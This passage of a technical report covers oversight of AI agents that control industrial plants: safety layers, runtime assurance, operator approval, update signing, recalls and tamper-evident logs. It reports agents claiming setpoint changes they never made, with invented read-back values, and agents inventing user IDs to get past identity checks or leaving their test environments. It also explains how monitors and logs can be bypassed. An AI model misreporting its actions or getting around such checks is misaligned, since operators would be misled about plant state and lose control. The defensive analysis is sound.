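| Log entry | Nothing at the time, but later a false account of events | Any harm that occurs before someone reads it |
| Fallback | Pressure that departs from the prediction | Harm that happens within a minute, or that the sensor doesn't show |

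A request must pass every check that can block it, and a good result on one can't offset a failure on another. Misra and colleagues use this rule because an AI can diagnose a fault correctly but propose an action that breaks the plant's procedures. They also count holding, verifying and escalating to a person as valid answers, so an agent with poor evidence doesn't lose points for leaving the equipment alone. Their framework includes two small example plants and no published results for any model, so nobody yet knows how often a correct diagnosis comes with a forbidden action.

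### What agents did with write access

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) report one of the few tests on real equipment. They let language model agents control a plant that dries air for a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant is a research facility but uses commercial machines and an industrial controller. The agents had to bring either the air's moisture or its temperature into a target range.

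Every command went through a software safety layer, which checked, in order, whether the agent could change that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the previous one. It then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the outcome. In each run, the agents could change only one setpoint, and they had to learn which one from the refusals.

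In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25 of them:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not permitted in this run | 15 |
| Total change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

Eleven of the 15 forbidden commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint. The plant's documentation advises adjusting it together with another setpoint that agents were allowed to change in some runs, so these requests made technical sense. An agent that knows more about a plant may therefore try to change more of it. The refusal rate of 41% is probably higher than it would be at a working plant, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell the agents their limits.

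The agents still reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs, so the tight limits didn't make them useless. But the runs didn't test some of the checks, because no agent requested a value outside the permitted range and no person changed a setpoint during a run. Moisture took at least 15 minutes to reach the band and temperature about an hour, so the test also gives little evidence about fast or dangerous processes.

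The agents' own reports were much less reliable than the log. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had never made. In one, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not changed, and both times it blamed the plant. An operator who relied on these messages would have been wrong about the state of the plant for hours.

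In each run, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims made by the open-weight model GLM-5.2 lacked supporting evidence, compared with between 4% and 19% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. However, gpt-5.6-sol was also one of the two AI judges that scored the claims. The GLM-5.2 figures are more relevant to an isolated plant, which can't call a closed model like gpt-5.6-sol over the internet.

Vyas and Gill's team tested the simulation step on a model of a chemical reactor. Whenever a fault occurred, a language model proposed new setpoints and a simulation tried them out. If the setpoints were rejected, the model received the reason and could retry up to five times. If it found no acceptable answer, a fixed safety routine took over. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The difference was largest when a cooling valve stuck nearly closed: GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten of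 those runs and GPT-4o-mini in four.

These failures mostly show that the weaker model was no help, since the checking simulation rejected its proposals before they could take effect. But the reactor was simulated too, so the checking simulation probably matched it far better than it would match real equipment. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't test an action against a fault that nobody has modelled. A run took 43 to 52 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a slow reactor but not for a pressure surge.

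Blocking an unsafe action doesn't guarantee that the agent's next one will be safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which agents invented user IDs to get past identity checks, and found other unsafe routes when software blocked the direct one. A harmless version of this happened at the Korean plant. Ten seconds after the safety layer blocked a change to the drying rotor, the agent changed the humidity setpoint, which it was allowed to do. Detailed refusal messages help an agent find both acceptable actions and gaps in the rules.

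Evidence from office computing has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run IT systems and networks. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

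The safety system in our example protects the pipe by stopping the pump, which also stops the oil. Runtime assurance is a way to intervene earlier and keep the process running. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and is described in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017).

A Simplex system has two controllers. The advanced one, which may be an AI, performs better but is too complex to verify. The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the process safe. A decision module, which they also verify, gives control to the baseline controller when necessary.

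The module can't wait until the process reaches a limit, because pumps and fluids take time to slow down. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety limits, from recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the process safe indefinitely. The module has to switch while the process is still recoverable. For the pump, the condition is:

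switch if p + v × t ≥ L − d

Here p is the measured pressure, v is the fastest it can rise, t is the time between checks, L is the safety limit, and d is how much further the pressure can rise after the baseline controller takes over. Suppose the pressure can rise by 2 bar per second, the module checks every 0.5 seconds, the limit is 75 bar, and the pressure can rise another 3 bar after the switch. The switching pressure is:

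75 − 3 − (2 × 0.5) = 71 bar

At 71 bar, the baseline controller takes over and reduces the pressure, so the pipeline delivers less oil but doesn't stop. The AI should get control back only after the process has settled. Otherwise the AI might push the pressure straight back up, and control would keep switching between it and the baseline controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time, called the dwell time, to prevent this.

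The guarantee fails if the process model is wrong. Suppose a valve closes unexpectedly fast and the pressure rises by 5 bar per second instead of 2. At 70.9 bar, the module leaves the AI in control. By the next check, the pressure is 73.4 bar. It can rise another 3 bar after the switch, to 76.4, and the safety system will then stop the pump.

False sensor data can defeat the module. If the sensor reads 4 bar too low, the module doesn't switch until the true pressure reaches 75 bar. If malware replays old readings, as Stuxnet did, the module may never switch. A second sensor on a separate cable helps if the module acts on the higher of the two readings.

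The third weakness is late switching. If the module shares a computer with the AI and stalls for three seconds, the pressure can rise from 70.9 to 76.9 bar before the next check. Engineers could allow for such delays with a larger margin, but checks every five seconds would require a switching pressure of 62 bar, which is the setpoint in our example, so the AI would lose control during normal operation.

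*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing time and caution in setting the switching condition. Engineers can calculate the condition in advance, which is fast but may restrict the AI more than necessary. The system can also calculate it during operation, but this takes more computing power when time is short.

Some processes are too complex for anyone to prove a baseline controller safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces this proof with checks during operation. In such designs, the system accepts a new command only if it also has a safe sequence of commands to follow afterwards. If it can't find one in time, it falls back on the last safe sequence it stored. In one of the paper's case studies,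 simulated F-16 aircraft avoided colliding even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

Simplex suits a pump because engineers can define safety as a pressure limit, but no similar number shows whether a rewritten control program is safe. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, therefore describes a long-term goal in which the language model chooses targets and operating modes, and a certified layer beneath it carries them out. The survey adds that the field still needs standard tests of how well language models control equipment.

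### Human approval and the return to operation without AI

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners warn against leaving safety decisions to language models. In our example, an agent could still suggest 62 bar, but engineers would have to set the 75-bar shutdown limit, and the agent should have no way to change it.

Where an AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest bringing in a person when a measurement crosses a safety threshold, another sensor gives a conflicting reading, or the plant changes state. This is more practical than asking for approval of every change, because people become careless when almost every request is fine.

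Suppose an operator receives 40 approval requests per shift and one in 500 is harmful. She will see a harmful one about once every 12 or 13 shifts, after approving hundreds of good ones. If she spends ten seconds on each, she isn't really checking them, and a confident explanation from the AI makes careful checking even less likely. Her approval then mainly records who to blame if a request turns out to be harmful.

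A plant can measure how well an operator reviews the AI's requests by occasionally sending her a deliberately wrong one, which the software will block even if she approves it. If she approves half of these tests, her approval is a weak safeguard and the automatic limits should be tighter. The plant can also let small changes through automatically, so that she has time to examine the few that matter. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against separate evidence, such as another instrument or their own senses.

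Operators also need a defined procedure for returning to operation without AI. The guidance calls for them to set thresholds for this in advance and to include AI failures in their safety procedures and incident plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. For the pump, the thresholds might be three refused requests in an hour or the loss of a pressure sensor. Any operator should be able to withdraw the AI's write access with a physical switch, without asking permission. Restoring access should require a second person and an explanation of what went wrong.

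### When the checks are not independent

These measures are weaker if the checks share hardware or software with the AI. If the policy engine runs on the same server, one crash can stop both, and an intruder who controls the operating system can rewrite the rules. Running the engine on a separate machine solves this, and limits inside the controller still apply if that machine fails.

Shared administrators are harder to avoid. If one account can update the model and edit the rules that limit it, anyone who steals that account's password can change both. A large utility can give these jobs to different teams, but a small plant may have one person who does both.

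A checker can also miss the same errors as the AI. If the agent plans with the same simulation that later tests its proposals, an error in the simulation will affect both the plan and the test. Two language models may make similar mistakes, which is one reason to base pass-or-fail checks on fixed rules and measurements. A checker can also lose its independence by accident. Joo and Kim had to replace one of their AI judges after discovering that it had access to their notes.

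An AI agent could also bypass the checks. If it found an engineer's password in a configuration file, it could log in to a controller directly, without sending the policy engine a request. In 2026, AI agents left test environments their developers had intended them to stay in. A perimeter built to block outsiders does not restrain software that the plant has installed inside it.

The Korean plant had such routes. Its records include an earlier incident in which a series of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server. The safety layer checks only the commands that pass through it, so an operator should configure the network to let the agent's server send commands only to the policy engine. Someone should then try to reach a controller from that server by every other route, and repeat the test after each network change.

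Staff can also relax the rules. During a busy week, a supervisor might raise the agent's upper limit from 68 to 73 bar and forget to change it back. Nobody outside an isolated plant would know until someone brought out the records. Many industrial controllers have a key switch that prevents reprogramming, but it helps only if people use it. In 2017, intruders loaded the Triton malware onto the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, where staff had left the key in the position that allowed changes.

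Rules that nobody could override would also be dangerous, because the engineers who wrote them can't foresee every emergency. A plant can let two people on site jointly override a rule until the end of the shift. They should not be able to override the safety system's shutdown limit, so that the pump still stops if a mistaken override lets the pressure rise above 75 bar.

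## Updating and withdrawing models at an isolated site

Equipment on site can keep an AI system within limits, but it can't repair the model. Corrections usually come from the model's publisher, which may be a vendor or the operator's own head office. A provider that hosts a model can replace it for every customer within hours, but an isolated plant receives the new version on removable media or over a one-way link into the site. Its staff must check for themselves whether the new version is genuine, current and better than the old one.

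### Drift and retesting

Suppose our gas-fired plant uses a model that predicts the exhaust temperature and warns of turbine trouble. Its predictions are normally off by about 3 °C. After the turbine gets new blades during an overhaul, they are off by 8 °C, and the model raises warnings every day. The model has probably drifted, because it learned how the turbine behaved with the old blades.

But a badly fitted blade could produce the same readings. Before anyone retrains the model, an engineer has to inspect the turbine or compare the readings with an instrument the model doesn't use. If the vendor retrains the model on data from a damaged turbine, the new version will treat the damage as normal.

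Drift is harder to notice in a model that predicts rare failures, because a model that can no longer detect them raises no alarms. The plant should therefore retest its models on fixed occasions, such as after every overhaul, sensor replacement or change to the control program, and at least once a year even if nothing seems to have changed. In a retest, engineers run the model on recorded cases with known outcomes. If the model fails, they can give it a smaller role or switch it off until a new version arrives.

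Retraining is not always the best remedy. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compare what a publisher can send to a disconnected site, and point out that a set of rules takes up only kilobytes and a person can read all of it. People can also read the documents behind a search assistant, though not the lists of numbers in its index. A model's weights take up gigabytes, and nobody can tell by reading them what has changed. If a new rule or a corrected manual would solve the problem, the plant's staff can review that update much more thoroughly than they could review new weights.

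### From the publisher to the running model

The publisher first collects everything the new version needs, including the weights, the matching inference software and the document index. It lists every file and its checksum in a manifest, which also gives the version number, an expiry date and the compatible hardware and software. For a document search system, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend recording where the documents came from, how the publisher split them into passages and which embedding model it used.

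The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key, ideally on a machine with no network connection. One signature covers the whole bundle, because a change to any file would change its checksum. At the plant, the bundle passes through the scanning station. A computer inside then checks the signature with a public key that the plant received earlier by a separate route, and recalculates every checksum. Another NERC standard, CIP-010, requires US grid companies to check a patch's authenticity before installing it, according to Fortress Information Security's *A Guide for Streamlining CIP-007 and CIP-010 Compliance*.

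Next, staff install the bundle on a replica, a server with the same hardware and software as the real one but no path to the control system. They run the old and new versions on the same recorded faults and compare the results. For the next two weeks, both versions process a live copy of the plant's data, while operators see only the old version's advice. This trial can reveal crashes, slow answers and false alarms, but it is a poor test for missed failures because the turbine probably won't fail in those two weeks.

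Recorded faults give only limited assurance too. Suppose the new model detects all 20 faults in the plant's records. A model that misses 14% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of doing this:

0.86²⁰ = 0.05

Even a perfect result on 20 cases can't rule out a miss rate above 10%. A single plant may not have 20 recorded faults, so the publisher should include cases from other plants. But the plant should keep some of its own cases secret, or the publisher may tune the model to pass the test, even unintentionally.

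The replica has to match the real server's settings as well as its hardware. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave the same model five passages per question instead of three, its share of correct answers fell from 75% to 52%. A technician might change the number of passages without thinking of it as an update.

An engineer who didn't prepare the update reviews the test results and approves it. Staff then activate it during a maintenance window. They should check the files again then, in case one has changed since verification. They install the new version beside the old one so they can switch back within minutes.

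For security, good update software refuses to install any model version older than the last one installed. It has no way to distinguish an engineer switching back to an earlier version from an intruder doing the same. The publisher can reissue the old model under a higher version number, but not while the plant is isolated. The plant therefore needs a locally approved exception for one earlier version, and the exception has to end if the publisher withdraws that version as unsafe.

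### Replayed and withheld updates

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the files since. It doesn't prove that the signer still had the right to use the key, that this is the latest version, or that the contents are correct.

The Update Framework, an open specification dating from 2009, closes some of these gaps. It was designed for software that fetches updates from a server, but most of its checks also work on files that arrive on a drive. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

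| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use | Use of a stolen key after the publisher has replaced it |
| Targets | The names, sizes and checksums of the files to install | Altered or substituted files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current file lists | A mixture that never belonged together, such as a new model with an old index |
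| Timestamp | A short statement that identifies the current snapshot | An old update that someone passes off as current |

The publisher keeps the root keys offline and can require several people to sign with them, so a thief would need more than one key. The timestamp key has to be on a connected machine because software uses it to renew the timestamp statement automatically. A thief with only that key can't get a harmful file installed.

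Suppose the plant runs version 12 of a model, and an intruder replaces the next delivery with a genuine copy of version 9, which has a known flaw. The signature on version 9 is still valid, but the plant's software rejects the delivery because its version number is lower than the one the software has stored.

An intruder could also remove the delivery, so that staff at the plant never learn of version 13. A signature check can't detect this because there is no file to check. The timestamp statement helps because it has an expiry date. If no newer statement has arrived by then, the software warns that someone may be withholding updates. It can't obtain the missing version, but staff then know to phone the publisher.

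Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular statements by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader at an isolated plant, where updates may arrive only through one person carrying a drive. But the protection is weaker there, because each statement has to stay valid until the next delivery. If deliveries come every 90 days, someone could withhold an update for about three months before the software detected it.

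Long gaps between deliveries also make it harder to replace keys. Both the old and new keys must sign each new list of root keys, and the plant's software has to work through every list in order. If the publisher has replaced its keys twice since the last delivery, the drive must contain both lists. An expired timestamp at the plant is less of a problem. VMware describes a test in which a client with an expired stored timestamp could still fetch new versions, so a plant should be able to resume updates after long isolation.

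The Update Framework doesn't install files or decide what to do when a check fails. It also can't establish trust in the first set of keys, which the plant has to obtain some other way. The software that carries out the checks may also be faulty. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* records that an implementation of the framework in the Go programming language didn't check version numbers properly, so an attacker could get older software installed.

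### The Raspberry Pi study

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested checks of this kind on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The computer ran a document search assistant using three small versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 in turn, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They blocked all network access in software, so the test didn't reproduce the physical isolation of an air gap.

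The documents consisted of 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. The team asked 300 questions in three groups of 100. The passages contained the answers to the first group. The second group covered the same topics, but the relevant passages didn't contain the answers. The third group was about seven articles that the researchers had left out. A trustworthy assistant would answer the first group and decline the rest.

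One check measured how similar the best passage was to the question and blocked an answer if the similarity was too low. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, was 0.97 for questions about the missing articles but only 0.68 for unanswerable questions on covered topics. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With a threshold that let through about 90% of answerable questions, the check stopped 88% of questions about the missing articles but only 28% of unanswerable questions on covered topics.

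The second group is hard because a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer. At a plant, an engineer might ask for the bolt torque on one pump when the manual gives it only for a similar pump. The same problem could arise after an update removes an outdated procedure, if the assistant then answers from the procedure for different equipment.

With two of the checks, the largest model declined 84% of the unanswerable questions on covered topics. Checking whether an answer's wording appeared in the passages helped little. Before the similarity check, this model had answered 23 of these questions, and 22 of those answers matched text in the passages. An engineer who looked up the quoted passage would find the words there, even though they don't answer the question.

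The researchers then tested document updates. Verifying a signed bundle took about 4.5 milliseconds, while calculating the index numbers for its passages took about 29 minutes. A publisher can therefore calculate these numbers elsewhere and leave even a very modest on-site computer to verify the bundle.

Two verifiers were each tested on nine kinds of bad update. The basic verifier checked the signature and the checksums. The layered one also checked the version number, the expiry date, whether the publisher had revoked the key, and whether the bundle was compatible with the installed embedding model.

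| Bad update | Signature and checksums only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired bundle | Accepted | Rejected |
| Bundle for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signature from a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signature from a revoked key, labelled as the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
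| Signature from an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

The basic verifier accepted six of the nine bad updates. The layered verifier rejected all nine and took about as long, so there is little reason to omit the extra checks. However, its first version had also accepted the mislabelled key. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake during their own review, corrected it and repeated the tests. An operator should therefore test a verifier with known bad updates before relying on it.

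The layered checks also depend on conditions that the team didn't test. An intruder who can reset the stored version number can get an old bundle accepted, and one who can set the clock back can do the same with an expired bundle.

The last experiment tested a bundle that contained false passages but was signed with the publisher's valid key. The team chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had previously answered correctly. Both verifiers accepted the bundle, and the model then answered none of the 30 correctly. It gave the planted false answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. The checks on the answers stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, because the false passages closely matched the questions and supported those answers.

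The study covered one device and one dataset of general knowledge, not plant manuals. The false passages also followed a template, which an editor might have noticed. The percentages may be quite different at a plant, but the main problem would remain because a signature can't show whether a document is true.

The publisher therefore has to check the contents before signing, for example by having a second expert compare each changed procedure with the equipment. After every update, plant staff can also test the assistant on the replica with a fixed list of questions that have known answers. A fall from 30 correct answers to none would be obvious, provided the list included the affected topics.

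### How long a fix waits

Careful checking takes time, and until it is finished the plant keeps running the old version. Suppose a delivery arrives every 90 days and testing takes 14 days. If someone finds a flaw on a random day and the publisher has a fix ready almost at once, the fix waits 45 days on average for the next delivery:

90 ÷ 2 + 14 = 59 days

If someone finds the flaw just after a delivery, the wait is 104 days.

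| Delivery | Testing | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 14 days | 59 days | 104 days |
| Every 90 days | 7 days | 52 days | 97 days |
| Every 30 days | 14 days | 29 days | 44 days |
| Special trip within 2 days | 3 days | At most 5 days | 5 days |

Switching to monthly deliveries saves a month, while halving the testing time saves only a week. Operators who want faster fixes should therefore change the delivery schedule first, and should arrange in advance for special trips to handle urgent flaws.

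The closest official standard for US power plants is NERC's CIP-007-6, *Cyber Security — System Security Management*. Owners of high- and medium-impact systems must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install the relevant ones or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. A patch could therefore wait 70 days before the owner has to act on it, and much longer if the plan allows. Unlike NERC's new rule on network monitoring, the patching rule has no exception for plants without a two-way connection, but it does exempt nuclear systems covered by the NRC's cybersecurity rule.

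A plant with 90-day deliveries can still comply with the rule on security patches if someone outside checks the lists of patches every month and the owner writes a plan for each patch that can't arrive in time. The rule presumably doesn't apply to a new model version that only corrects drift, since that isn't a security patch. There would then be no deadline for replacing a model that has stopped recognising failing bearings.

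A commentary published on Energy Central criticises the standard for ignoring how dangerous a flaw is, so companies may spend time on patches that make little difference. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 instead recommends prioritising flaws by risk and patching the worst within as little as three days. One of its criteria is public exposure, which a server in an isolated network doesn't have.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that attackers exploited 189 of the 495, or 38%, within 31 days of publication. A plant with an average wait of 59 days would usually be too late for those flaws.

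*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's security company Mandiant, reports an even shorter time. It estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus 7 days, which means that attackers began, on average, a week before a patch was released. The figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The two companies study different sets of flaws, and Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, so the figures aren't directly comparable. No update schedule can help against a flaw that attackers exploit before the patch comes out, so the plant then has to rely on its boundary and on limits inside the network.

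These figures exaggerate the danger to an isolated model server. They cover only exploited flaws, and in the first half of 2026 VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new flaws published. A third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, which a turbine controller doesn't run. An intruder also has to reach the server before exploiting a flaw in it.

AI may shorten the time further. POWER Magazine's *Project Glasswing* warns that AI can now find flaws faster than people can patch them. In August 2026, US agencies said that AI had greatly reduced the time and skill needed to attack industrial controllers (Help Net Security, *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers*, 2026). But the attackers in that warning were looking for controllers they could reach over the internet. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited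 only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. For now, AI may affect plants more by adding to their workload, because the number of published flaws rose by 45% in six months and someone has to decide which of them matter.

### What an update can bring in

Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* presents prompt patching as a defence against supply-chain attacks, which often exploit flaws in third-party software. But updates come through the same supply chain, so each one may introduce a fault or let in an intruder.

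On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. A plant that received updates every 90 days would almost certainly have avoided the faulty file, because CrowdStrike would have withdrawn it long before the next delivery.

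Delaying updates was much less useful against the attack on the software company SolarWinds. Intruders broke into its systems in September 2019, and in February 2020 they began hiding a backdoor in updates to its network management product. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its genuine key. Up to 18,000 customers installed them between March and June, and nobody discovered the backdoor until December. It could lie dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a plant might well have seen nothing suspicious in a 14-day test.

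An isolated plant would still have been safer than most SolarWinds customers, because the intruders controlled the backdoor over the internet. A self-contained attack such as Stuxnet would not have needed that connection. The SolarWinds attack is therefore a reason to protect the publisher's build system, and to have a second team rebuild the software from its source code and compare the two builds before anyone signs the release.

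More frequent updates bring fixes sooner but also create more opportunities for failure. Suppose one update in 100 contains a serious fault that the plant's tests miss. With four updates a year, the chance of at least one such fault is:

1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.04, or 4%

If each update has a 1% chance of causing a problem, a plant that installs 12 a year has an 11% chance of at least one problem. The 1% is only an assumption, but because the risk grows with each update, a plant shouldn't treat all updates alike. It can bring in an urgent security fix by special trip and leave a slightly better language model until the next scheduled delivery. Small updates are also easier to test, so the publisher should avoid combining a security fix with a new model.

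### Recalls and permissions that expire

Sometimes a publisher has to withdraw a model before it has a replacement, for example after discovering that someone tampered with the training data. A provider can do this centrally for models that it hosts. Staff at an isolated plant learn of the withdrawal from the next delivery or by phone, and have to remove the model themselves. If the notice gets lost, the model may keep running for years.

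A time-limited permission allows a recall to take effect even if the notice never reaches the site. The site's policy engine accepts the model's requests only with a signed, unexpired permission, which the publisher stops renewing when it recalls the model. This follows the principle in The Update Framework's *Security* that "trust should expire if it is not renewed."

If the publisher recalls a model just after renewing its permission and no notice gets through, the model can run until that permission expires. If the plant receives a new permission every week over an inward one-way link, a 10-day limit on each permission would leave three days for problems with the link, and a recalled model could run for at most 10 days after the recall.

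An isolation period upsets this arrangement, because no renewals can come in. For the AI to keep working through 90 days of isolation, L has to be at least 90, even if a new permission arrives on the day the plant disconnects. If the plant disconnects without warning, its permission may already be a week old:

L = 90 + 7 = 97 days

A recalled model could then also run for 97 days, including the whole isolation period. No single value of L solves this problem, because a short one stops a sound model in the second week of an emergency and a long one may let a dangerous model run until the emergency is over.

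One solution is to let people at the plant revoke the permission. An operator who sees the model fail a retest can then stop it without asking anyone outside. As with write access, one person should be able to shorten a permission, but extending it should require two.

Local authority works less well for flaws that only the publisher knows about. News of a recall may still arrive by phone, radio or courier, although CISA expects telecommunications to be unreliable in a conflict. An intruder could phone in a false recall to switch off a model that detects attacks. To prevent this, the publisher can put the checksum of a long random code in each permission and keep the code secret. To recall the model, the publisher reads out the code over the phone, and equipment at the plant checks that the code's checksum matches the one in the permission.

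Another solution is to reduce the AI's permissions step by step when renewals stop:

| What the AI may do | How long after the last renewal |
|---|---|
| Change set points within limits | 10 days |
| Propose changes for an operator to approve | 30 days |
| Give advice | 97 days |

A recalled model could then act on its own for at most 10 days, even if nobody heard about the recall. In exchange, the plant loses automatic adjustments for most of a 90-day isolation period, when it may also be short of staff. That is acceptable if the AI only saves fuel and conventional control can take over. If the plant can't run safely without the AI, that dependence is a more serious problem than how long the permission lasts.

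The two solutions work best together, because reduced permissions limit the damage from flaws that local staff don't know about, and local revocation lets them withdraw a model when they see a flaw.

Expiry dates also give power to whoever renews the permissions. If the vendor renews them, a bankruptcy or contract dispute could shut off a plant's AI just as a recall would. An operator can avoid this by renewing permissions from its own head office and treating the vendor's recall as urgent advice, but then someone there has to follow the vendor's announcements and be willing to act on them. With an open-weight model, the operator has to organise recalls itself in any case.

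After a recall, staff also need to find the copies of the model on the replica, the spare server and the backups. Otherwise, if an attack during an isolation period forces them to rebuild the server from an offline backup, the recalled model would come back with it. The backup might also restore an old version number, and the update software would then accept old bundles again. Staff can guard against both problems by keeping a printed list with the backups that gives the latest version number and every recalled version.

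## Auditing an isolated AI system from outside

When a publisher recalls a model by phone, someone at the plant eventually reports that the model has been removed, and the publisher cannot check. Other outsiders have the same problem. A regulator wants to know whether the operator followed the rules, the head office wants to know whether staff approved the AI's actions, and the vendor wants to know whether the model still works. None of them can log in to the system, so they depend on the plant's records and need some reason to trust those records.

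### What the records should contain

Nobody can check a statement such as "our AI is under control", because it leaves open what evidence would count against it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an AI agent must specify four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the head office of our oil pipeline could ask the pumping station to show that every set point the agent changed in March matched an operator's prior approval, under version 7 of the station's rules.

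For the agent's request to raise the pump's pressure to 62 bar, the station would need these records, each with a time and a sequence number:

| What to record | Entry for this request | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own account | Policy engine |
| Input | Pressure readings, planned valve closure | Software that feeds data to the agent |
| Output | Request for 62 bar, with the agent's explanation | Policy engine |
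| Versions | Model, rules, documents and settings in use | Policy engine and model server |
| Approval | Operator's name, 62 bar, valid for five minutes | Approval system |
| Override | Any rule that staff relaxed, who relaxed it and until when | Policy engine |
| Effect | 62 bar, as read from the controller | Historian |

The agent needs an account that no person or ordinary machine uses, as CISA and its partners advise. In a case that Zhao constructed, a mail server shows four emails from one account, but the agent's log contains only three. People could also use that account, so an auditor can't tell who sent the fourth email.

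Approvals need a record outside the agent's software. In the same constructed case, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching record. The chat entry shows only that someone apparently clicked a button. The approval must also include the exact value. Zhao criticises a draft internet standard because its minimum log fields cover the requested action but omit details such as an email's recipient. At a pumping station, a log with that gap would show that an operator had approved a new set point, but not which one.

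For an assistant that searches documents, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis suggest recording the version of the document bundle, the similarity scores, the result of each check and the passage the assistant cited. An investigator could then work out which documents were available and why the assistant answered. But if the model answers from what it learned in training, these records contain no source for the answer.

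### Detecting changes to a log

Someone at the site could edit the log after an incident. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function H turns any record into a short code, and each new code also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

A reader can check a toy version of the chain by hand. It starts from 0, and each new code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by 37, adding the new record and keeping the last three digits. The first record is the agent's request for 64 bar, the second is its request for 62 bar, and the third is the 62 bar read back from the controller.

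| Entry | Record | Calculation | Code | Code if someone changes the first record to 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 37 × 0 + 64 = 64 | 064 | 061 |
| 2 | 62 | 37 × 64 + 62 = 2,430 | 430 | 319 |
| 3 | 62 | 37 × 430 + 62 = 15,972 | 972 | 865 |

If a supervisor changes the first record to hide the refused request, the record's code will no longer match it. He can make the chain consistent again by recalculating all three codes, but it will then end in 865 instead of 972, and anyone who wrote down the original final code will notice.

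A three-digit code is easy to forge, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that uses SHA-256 to chain together records of AI agents' decisions. The software can locate the first break in the chain, but it can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the chain with a code stored elsewhere.

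A hash of the AI system's log, stored outside the plant, serves as a checkpoint for auditors. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters when written in hexadecimal, so the plant can send one over a one-way link every minute, or someone can read it out over the phone. New log entries can be rewritten undetected until the next checkpoint, which can be one minute away with a link or up to 90 days away if the hashes leave on a drive every 90 days.

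It also matters who holds the checkpoints. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log runs within the operator's own systems. A head office that keeps the checkpoints can catch a dishonest plant, but a regulator that suspects the head office needs its own copy of them.

A checkpoint can't restore lost log entries. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, operators erased the controllers' logs when they reset the equipment. A checkpoint would have proved that the entries had existed, but investigators would still have needed a second copy of the logs to read them.

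### Events that nobody recorded

If the agent changes a set point through a route that bypasses the policy engine, the log does not record the change. The next legitimate action follows entry 972 as usual, and every checkpoint matches.

Zhao proves that examining this log alone cannot reveal whether the agent made a change that the log omits. The agent could have made only the logged changes in March, or it could have made one more. If the log is identical in both cases, any test of it gives the same result for both, so the test must be wrong about one of them unless it returns "undecidable".

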